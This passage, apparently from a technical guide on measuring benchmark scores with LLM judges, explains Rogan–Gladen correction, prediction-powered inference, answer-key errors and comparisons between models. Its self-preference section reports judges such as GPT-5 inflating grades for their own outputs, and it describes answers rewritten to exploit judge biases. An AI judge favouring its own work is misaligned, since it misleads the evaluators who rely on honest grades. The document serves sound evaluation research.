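With the judge in the example, a model that got everything wrong would score 20% on average, and each extra point of accuracy would add 0.7 points. A model with 40% accuracy would average 48%, and one with 90% accuracy would average 83%. The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel on average when θ equals (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is two thirds here. The judged score is too high on average when accuracy is below that value and too low when accuracy is above it.

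Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/J

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a benchmark score for the judge's errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The corrected score is (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge passes and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 passes 700 of 1,000 answers, the estimate is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 71.4%. For a judge that gets 10% of verdicts wrong on both correct and wrong answers, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and the formula turns the expected score of 66% back into the true 70%.

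### The interval around the corrected score

The corrected score depends on three estimates: the judged score, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, get its variance by error propagation. The slopes of the estimate are 1/J for the judged score, (1 − θ)/J for specificity and −θ/J for sensitivity. The three estimates come from different answers, so their covariances are zero. Squaring each slope, multiplying it by the binomial variance of that input and adding up the results gives

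Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of test items, m₀ the number of wrong answers in the calibration set and m₁ the number of correct ones. In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are:

| Term | Value | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: judged score from 1,000 items | 0.00021 | 26% |
| Calibration set: specificity from 100 wrong answers | 0.00013 | 16% |
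| Calibration set: sensitivity from 100 correct answers | 0.00046 | 57% |

They add up to 0.00080. Dividing by J², or 0.49, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.04 points. The 95% interval is therefore 71.4% plus or minus 7.9 points, compared with plus or minus 2.8 for the uncorrected score.

Part of the widening comes from dividing by J. Even if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would be plus or minus 4.1 points. The rest comes from estimating those rates on the calibration set, and adding test items does not reduce it. With unlimited test items, the interval would still be plus or minus 6.8 points.

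For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary passes and fails to each count and shift the interval's centre slightly. In the example, this gives an interval from 63.9% to 80.3%. They also suggest labelling more of whichever answers, correct or wrong, contribute more uncertainty. Their rule would split the 200 labels into about 125 correct and 75 wrong answers, but this only narrows the simple interval from ±7.9 to ±7.7 points.

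The same correction works for grades with more than two levels, but it needs many more error rates. With six grades, the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge turns each grade into each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when reviewing 1,000 papers. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept", although only 250 deserved one. The correction brought the average down to 264, but the corrected count had a standard error of 11.8 papers, compared with 2.4 for the uncorrected count.

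### Coverage in simulation and on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration answers. They tried 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100% and repeated each case 10,000 times. The usual interval around the judged score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values near the point where the judge's mistakes cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy.

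They then used votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) to estimate how often people preferred each of six models to its opponents. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the human votes were treated as correct. In each of 100 random splits, 10% of the votes formed the calibration set and the other 90% were withheld when making the estimate. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model. The intervals were also very wide, averaging 18 to 27 points from end to end.

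### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and doesn't use the number of labelled answers that are correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses that number.

Suppose a model answers 1,200 questions, and people grade a random 200 of the answers. They find 146 correct (73%). The judge marks 144 of the same 200 correct (72%), and 700 of the other 1,000 (70%).

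1. Start with the judged score on the 1,000 answers without human labels, 70%.
2. Compare people and judge on the 200 labelled answers. The judge's score there is 1 point too low.
3. Add this difference to the judged score, which gives 71%.

The judge's average error cancels, so the evaluator never has to estimate sensitivity or specificity. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

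estimate = human score + λ × (judged score on unlabelled answers − judged score on labelled answers)

The judge passed 72% of the labelled answers but only 70% of the rest, so the labelled questions were probably a little easier than average. The human score of 73% should therefore come down somewhat. The weight λ determines how much. With λ at 1 the result is the same as plain PPI, and with λ at 0 it is the human score alone. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones:

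λ = n/(n + m) × Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ)

Y is the human label, Ŷ the judge's verdict, n the number of unlabelled answers and m the number of labelled ones. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a judged score of 70%, λ is 0.57, and the estimate is 73 − 0.57 × 2, or 71.9%. If the judge is useless, the covariance between Y and Ŷ is zero, so λ is zero and the method uses only the human labels.

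Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. They prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass/fail grades no method of this general kind beats PPI++ with the best λ. Their formulas give these intervals for the same judge and a true accuracy of 71.4%:

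| Method | 95% interval, points either side |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 2.8, but centred 1.4 points too low |
| People alone, 200 answers | 6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.7 |
| PPI | 5.7 |
| PPI++ | 4.9 |

Averaging the human labels and ignoring the judge would work better here than using Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ is as precise as averaging about 330 human labels, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts improve precision as much as about 130 extra human labels would.

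Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 answers and labels for 1% to 10% of them. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and labels for 10% of them. Over 1,000 random splits, PPI++ had close to the intended 90% coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate but were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale. Coverage of the uncorrected interval ranged from almost perfect to 0%.

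The judges in that test were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and neither agreed closely with the voters. The 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone have given 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, by the binomial formula. With judges this weak, even PPI++ apparently added no precision beyond what the human votes gave.

### When the assumptions fail

PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same on the labelled answers as on the answers under test, so the share of correct answers can differ between the two.

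Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, and the judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8. The judged score is 55%. An evaluator reuses an old calibration set in which 75% of the answers were correct and the judge passed 72.5%. The judge's score on that set was 2.5 points too low, so PPI raises 55% to 57.5%, further from the truth. PPI++ relies more on the old human labels and gives about 65%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or exactly 50%. Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same pattern, which is their main reason for preferring Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals.

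The Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the judge's error rates change, for example because the judge is more lenient with long answers and the new answers are longer. Error rates can also differ between tested models, which matters most when evaluators compare models. The variance formula covers neither problem, because it includes only the chance error in estimating the rates from a finite sample.

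Even when every assumption holds, a low J makes the corrected interval wide. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, J is 0.2, and dividing by J multiplies any error in the inputs by five. With 1,000 test items, 200 calibration answers and a true accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval would be plus or minus 37 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that J was close to zero for the model Gemma 3 12B's answers to the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy on those questions covered most of the scale. PPI++ was the most accurate method overall for single models.

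### When correction is worse than none

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can make the typical error larger. In the example with 700 passes, the expected judged score is only 1.4 points below the true accuracy of 71.4%, because that accuracy happens to be near the point where the judge's mistakes cancel. With this bias and a standard error of 1.45 points, the uncorrected score has a root-mean-square error of about 2.0 points, compared with about 4.0 points for the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

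The uncorrected interval contains the true accuracy only 83% of the time. With 10,000 items, that would fall to about 12%. If the model's true accuracy were 40%, the judged score would be 8 points too high, and correcting it would clearly help.

Lee and colleagues report a case where correction made the ranking less accurate. They ranked the six Chatbot Arena models by judged win rate and checked how often the order exactly matched the one from human votes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the votes in the calibration set, the uncorrected order matched in 86% of the splits and the corrected order in only 46%. Correction helped when the calibration set had 40% of the votes, with the corrected order matching in 75% of the splits and the uncorrected order in 61%. It also helped with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and the 10% calibration set, where the corrected order matched in 37% of the splits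 and the uncorrected order never did.

Limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range can reduce the variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy and both error rates together, and restrict each rate to a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Letting the error rates vary with the judge's stated confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. They also prove that if the error rates are fixed at assumed values and those values are wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects, so the unrestricted method eventually does better.

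### How often judges are wrong

Recent measurements of J range from almost 0 to about 0.9, depending on the judge and the task:

| Judge and task | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, checklists for science answers (Zhu) | 99.9% | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| LLM judge, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law* (2026)) | 85.0% | 96.8% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro (Chen and colleagues) | 82% | 64% | 0.46 |
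| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback on student programs (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*) | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B (Chen and colleagues) | 64% | 50% | 0.14 |

In the two comparisons with Claude Opus 4, sensitivity is how often the judge chose Claude when the human voter did. People often disagree about which of two good answers is better, so a low J there does not necessarily mean the judge made obvious mistakes.

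Jain and colleagues asked 14 language models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be right about 91% of the time on this feedback, but it would give a model with 50% accuracy a score of 85.5%. A program that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time, with a J of 0.

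The 14 judges tended to pass the same invalid feedback, so a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%. Jain and colleagues got better results by estimating all the judges' error rates together, using human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback. Their largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

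Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's legal answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but its score was about 10 points too low because nearly all its mistakes were rejections of answers that people had accepted. It may, for example, fail an answer that is consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

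Judges can also err in different directions on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and a model called Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. *SLMJury* (2026) found that when small open models graded answers to reasoning questions, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

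A judge's error rates on one subject may not apply to another. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Fiedler measured a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B's mathematics answers and 0.18 for its biology answers. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J, each with its own interval, next to any corrected score.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the consequence if people also make mistakes. If they accept a share s of the correct answers and a share α of the wrong ones, the share they accept overall is

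r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

The equation for the judged score also applies to human graders. Suppose they accept 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. At a true accuracy of 71.4%, they accept 69.3% of the answers. A larger calibration set from the same model would bring both the Rogan–Gladen and PPI estimates closer to 69.3%, rather than the true 71.4%, and would narrow their intervals around 69.3%.

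An evaluator who knows s and α can solve the equation for θ, but measuring s and α requires more reliable graders, such as experts with more time. If none exist, the evaluator can instead estimate the share of answers that the kind of human grader already used would accept. The human error rates then no longer bias the estimate, but the score may be less useful to readers who want to know how many answers are correct.

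### Errors in the answer key

If a benchmark's answer key contains an error, a judge can apply the key perfectly and still give the wrong verdict. Human graders who use the same key will make the same mistake. The calibration set then shows complete agreement, so neither Rogan–Gladen nor PPI corrects the error.

In the best-known dispute, FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI tools for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. About 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. When the benchmark was made, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. The benchmark's makers later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated the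 rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected.

The benchmark's makers accepted only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly according to the key. This probably increased the number of wrong keys, because a model is more likely to disagree with a key that is wrong. Wrong keys mostly lower scores, because a model that gives the right answer fails the item. If 29% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 71%.

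*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using subject experts and repeated attempts by several models. It confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanations, which do not affect scores. One revised question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts a word if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The revised answer is 100%, which is correct in theory.

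Zhai and colleagues then compared models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the revision:

| Model | Original, all questions | Revised, all questions | Original, changed questions only | Revised, changed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
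| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The overall scores rose by 8 to 12 points. With all 2,500 questions, the usual 95% interval for a score near 40% would extend only 1.9 points either side. The increase may be somewhat too large, since the reviewers used models' answers to help find faulty questions. They would have been less likely to notice a wrong answer key if the models agreed with it.

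An evaluator could treat the 689 uncertain questions like answers that an extraction program cannot read, and report two scores, one counting all of the model's answers to them as correct and one counting none. These bounds would be nearly 28 points apart on the full benchmark. Dropping the questions avoids this gap, but the score then covers only questions whose answers experts could settle.

Answer-key errors can also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faulty items from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks built from them, sometimes as many variants of the same question. A model that answers the original question correctly may be marked wrong on every variant, so such items need clustered standard errors.

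## Comparing two models: when judge error cancels and when it does not

People often use benchmark scores to find out which of two models is better, and for that purpose the exact scores may not matter. If an LLM judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers, the errors in its uncorrected scores largely cancel in the comparison. In several recent tests, the judge's sensitivity or specificity differed between models, and in one of those tests the weaker model scored well above the stronger one.

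### Equal error rates shrink the gap

A model with accuracy θ gets an average judged score of Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J is Youden's J and q₀ is the judge's specificity. If the judge has the same error rates on models A and B, subtracting one score from the other removes the constant 1 − q₀:

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B)

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this relation and recommend choosing judges by J for that reason.

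With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the judge has a J of 0.7. If A is 70% accurate and B is 75% accurate, their judged scores average 69.0% and 72.5%. B stays ahead, but the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5 because the errors cancel only partly: A's score is 1 point too low and B's is 2.5. The better model scores higher on average whenever J is above zero.

A smaller gap is harder to detect because the random scatter of the scores hardly changes. If each model answers its own set of items, the evaluator needs about twice as many items here as with perfect grading.

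On real data, one judge can preserve the order of the models while another changes it, as happened in the Arena rankings by Lee and colleagues.

### Different error rates create a gap

Now suppose A and B are both 70% accurate. The judge's specificity is 0.8 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, perhaps because B explains its correct answers more clearly.

| | True accuracy, A and B | Sensitivity, A and B | Judged score, A and B |
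|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | 70% and 75% | 0.90 and 0.90 | 69.0% and 72.5% |
| B is graded more generously | 70% and 70% | 0.90 and 0.95 | 69.0% and 72.5% |

In the second row, the judge alone creates the 3.5-point gap. The judged scores are the same in both rows, so they cannot show which case applies.

When both the accuracies and the error rates differ, the judged gap is

p_A − p_B = J_B(θ_A − θ_B) + θ_A(q₁A − q₁B) − (1 − θ_A)(q₀A − q₀B)

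where q₁ is sensitivity. The first term is the true gap, shrunk by J, and the other two come from differences in how the judge treats the models. If most answers are correct, a difference in sensitivity matters more than an equal difference in specificity. At 70% accuracy, a 5-point difference in sensitivity moves the gap by 3.5 points, while a 5-point difference in specificity moves it by 1.5.

Correcting both scores with the same error rates widens the false gap. With A's rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 70% for A and 75% for B.

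### Pairing narrows the interval around the false gap

When models A and B answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract A's score from B's on each question and calculate the standard error from these differences. Hard questions lower both models' scores, so the effect of difficulty largely cancels. Judge errors that shift both scores in the same direction also largely cancel. If the judge overrates B's answers more than A's, the extra amount stays in the average difference.

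With 1,000 items and no pairing, the 95% interval for the gap in the example would be 3.5 ± 4.0 points, which includes zero. If the two models' judged scores on an item have a correlation of 0.4, pairing narrows the interval to 3.5 ± 3.1 points, which excludes zero. Because the models are equally accurate, the interval is supposed to exclude zero only 5% of the time. Over many repetitions, the paired interval would exclude it about 60% of the time and the unpaired one about 41%. With 10,000 items, the paired interval would be about 3.5 ± 1.0 points and would almost always exclude zero.

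The paired interval is correct for the gap in judged scores, which is 3.5 points, but not for the gap in accuracy.

### A confident result in the wrong direction

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler calculated the true accuracies from the answer key. The gaps below are Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

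| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Judged gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
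| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 (−8.3 to +0.5) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 (−1.9 to +4.3) |

Six of the eight intervals miss the true gap. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead, but both judges put Qwen ahead by more than 11 points, with intervals far from zero.

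Most of the biology reversal comes from a difference in the judge's sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. In the formula above, that difference alone moves the gap by 18.5 points in Qwen's favour, while the shrunken true gap gives Gemma 3 only 1.8 points. Gemma 4 31B also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause may lie in how Gemma 3 wrote out its reasoning. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, if weak reasoning happened to end in the right letter, but they were still errors for anyone using the judge to measure accuracy.

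Mistral Large's result for law looks right only by luck. With J at about 0.16 for both models, equal error rates would have shrunk the gap from 2.6 points to 0.4. But Fiedler found that the judge overstated both models' accuracy by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same.

Correction did not fix the biology comparison. Fiedler first applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates for both models, as an evaluator might do to save on labelling. This divides the judged gap by Qwen's J, so Mistral Large's gap of −12.7 became −33.0. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals roughly 100 points wide. PPI++, with labelled answers from each model, put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14 to 15 points. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, where Gemma 3's lead seems to have been larger by chance.

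Fiedler also simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. J was 0.3 for one model and varied from 0.3 to 0.6 for the other. When J differed most between the models, correcting both with the same error rates produced more bias and worse interval coverage than no correction. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95%.

The MMLU-Pro test used small models and an unusually hard judging task. Errors this large are less likely when a strong judge only has to compare a final answer with a key.

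### Agents and their trajectories

A judge grades an AI agent by reading its trajectory, a record of its actions, tool calls and outputs over the many steps of a task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between agents even if the judge does not know which agent it is grading.

For example, suppose a judge passes 90% of successful short trajectories but only 60% of successful long ones, and fails 80% of unsuccessful trajectories of any length. Two agents each complete half of their tasks. Short trajectories make up 80% of the first agent's successes and 20% of the second's. The judge's sensitivity is then 0.84 for the first agent and 0.66 for the second, so their judged scores are 52% and 43%.

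Ameur and colleagues prove how far off the Rogan–Gladen estimate will be, with enough data, if an evaluator uses one sensitivity s₀ and one specificity t₀ for every agent:

B = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)]/J₀

Here s and t are the judge's average sensitivity and specificity on that agent's own trajectories, and J₀ is s₀ + t₀ − 1. The worse of two agents will rank higher if its B exceeds the better agent's B by more than the true gap between them.

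A majority vote over repeated verdicts may not help. If the judge has only a 40% chance of passing each successful long trajectory, a majority vote over many independent verdicts would pass almost none of them.

In a simulation with four agents, the estimate with shared error rates never produced the correct ranking in 250 runs. For the worst-affected agent it was off by 24.5 points on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true success rates only 1.6% of the time. The researchers then simulated people grading a random sample of each agent's trajectories. They combined those grades with predictions based on the judge's verdicts and the trajectories' features, an approach closely related to PPI. The bias fell below 0.3 points and coverage rose to 94–95%.

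An evaluator could instead estimate the error rates for each type of trajectory, but this takes many labels. In another simulation with 48 types, 4,800 labelled trajectories left an average error of 7.7 points. Grading a random 12% of the agents' own trajectories reduced that error to about 2 points.

Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested this on live judges. Their main results use partly synthetic data. They have planned an experiment on whether trajectory length itself causes errors, but have not run it.

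Some evidence comes from real trajectories. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four models. In an earlier analysis of these data, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges based on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini passed 84% to 88% of the successful trajectories in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long tasks may be harder to judge for reasons other than length.

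Newer judges also miss many successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that several LLM judges passed only 35% to 65% of the successful trajectories in a sample of 292 from the same benchmark. The judges were given shortened text and no screenshots, which may explain some of the misses.

### Preferences for a judge's own answers

A judge may also grade its own answers, or those of related models, more generously than others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded against checklists. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges, after adjusting for how strict the judge was overall.

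GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many by this measure, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such preference. The error in a comparison is the difference between the judge's errors on the two models. GPT-5 also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an extra 2.0 points, so its judging shifted that comparison in its own favor by only 2.6 points. It scored GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points too low, which shifted that comparison in its favor by 6.2 points.

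The same study tested judges on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where running the code shows whether it passes each test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. Its verdicts were 97% correct overall, so the effect on scores was much smaller than this ratio suggests. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of similar difficulty, which suggests that the bias isn't only due to a strong model's mistakes, which may be harder to spot. On another benchmark, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

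A judge can appear to favour its own model family because of the types of fault that different models make. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that apparent self-preference disappeared after accounting for fault type. The comparison between models can still be wrong, because if a judge overlooks one type of fault, models that often make it get inflated scores.

### Length and style

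Current judges seem to have no general preference for long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was about 0.01 at most.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested LLM judges by padding the better of two answers with redundant sentences. It counted a judge as biased only if the padding changed at least 5 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. All five of the 2026 judges tested were biased against the padding, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured it. These results are compatible with the near-zero correlation, because long answers often contain more useful content as well as more padding.

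The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama judges preferred expanded answers (+0.24 to +0.44), while Claude preferred shorter ones (−0.12). A wordy model could therefore gain from one judge and lose from another.

Other features of style can mislead judges. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) identified biases in seven small open models, such as overvaluing novel information, and rewrote wrong answers to exploit them. The rewrites raised the models' error rates in choosing between a right and a wrong answer by an average of 6.9 points.

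### Evidence for cancellation

High overall accuracy does not show that a judge's errors cancel. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer had an overall F1 score, a common measure of classifier performance, of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers, depending on the prompt given to the tested models. In one comparison of two prompts, the scorer's grades showed a gap of 9.3 points, whereas the reference grades showed a gap of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

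The reference grades came from another LLM, and the sample was too small to show that the scorer's error rates differed between prompts. But the same algebra applies to comparing prompts and comparing models. Crayton recommends checking the comparison itself on matched cases.

To claim that judge error cancels, a report on two models would need human grades for both models' answers, preferably to the same random sample of items. It should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J, but warns that a difference near zero is not enough to show that the error cancels.

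J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) can be the same for two models even when the judge is more lenient towards one. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.80 for model A, and 0.95 and 0.75 for model B. J is 0.70 for both, but if both models are 70% accurate, B's judged score is 5 points higher. A judge that favours its own outputs could produce this pattern.

The most direct evidence of whether judge error cancels is the difference between the judged gap and the human gap on the same items, reported with its own confidence interval. Estimating this difference precisely can take many human labels. In the example with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.95, human grades for both models on 200 items would measure it only to within 6.6 points, assuming the judge's errors on the two models are independent. Narrowing this to 3.5 points would take about 700 items, or 1,400 human grades.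 Under the assumptions used for the paired interval, those 1,400 grades would measure the true gap to within about 2.4 points without the judge.

The check needs far fewer items when the judge is good. If the judge were wrong on only 2% of each model's answers, about 125 items would be enough to measure the difference to within 3.5 points.

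## Choice of judge and prompt: error or part of the definition?

Different judges can give the same answers very different scores. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models grade Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 8.39 with Llama 3.3 70B. The published 95% margins for the five judges range from 0.15 to 0.27 points. The paper's variance estimates imply margins about twice as wide, but even those are far smaller than the 2.4-point gap between these two judges.

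An evaluator could treat the gap between judges' averages as error and widen the interval to include it. Or the evaluator could define the score as one named judge's average, and then the other judges' averages measure different quantities.

### Crossing items, judges and prompts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, divides the variance of a score into the amounts contributed by each source, called variance components. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the theory treats a test's items, judges and occasions as a sample from a "universe" of others that the evaluator might equally well have used.

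To estimate the components, the evaluator uses a crossed design, in which every judge grades every answer with every version of the grading prompt, ideally several times. If one judge's average over all the answers is higher than the others', that judge is more lenient, and the difference contributes to the judge component. Two judges may also have the same average but disagree about which answers are good, which is an interaction between items and judges. Repeated runs with the same judge, prompt and answer show how much of the remaining variation is random.

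Suppose three judges grade the same 1,000 answers once each, with one prompt, and pass 68%, 70% and 75% of them. The variance of these pass rates is 13 squared percentage points. Some of it comes from disagreements about individual answers that don't fully average out over 1,000 items. If the interaction and the random noise have a combined variance of 0.1 per verdict, they contribute 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 squared percentage point. The remaining 12 are the judge component, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points between judges. When there are more sources of variation, evaluators usually use a statistical program to estimate all the components together.

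Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a simulated example. Three LLM judges grade 120 English learners' written requests to a professor from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 grades. The estimated components are:

| Source | Variance | Shrinks with more |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.089 | Items |
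| Judges' average strictness | 0.077 | Judges |
| Prompts' average strictness | 0.053 | Prompts |
| Item × judge | 0.154 | Items or judges |
| Item × prompt | 0.052 | Items or prompts |
| Judge × prompt | 0.009 | Judges or prompts |
| Item × judge × prompt | 0.072 | Items, judges or prompts |
| Repeated runs and other noise | 0.108 | Items, judges, prompts or runs |

Repeated runs of the same judge and prompt agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But average grades ranged from 2.41 to 2.97 across judges, a difference that rerunning one judge would not have revealed.

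### Projecting the error of a new design

Once the evaluator has the components, the next step is to calculate how precise a different design would be. Each component is divided by the number of levels over which the new design averages it. For n items, J judges, P prompts and R runs, the variance of the average score is

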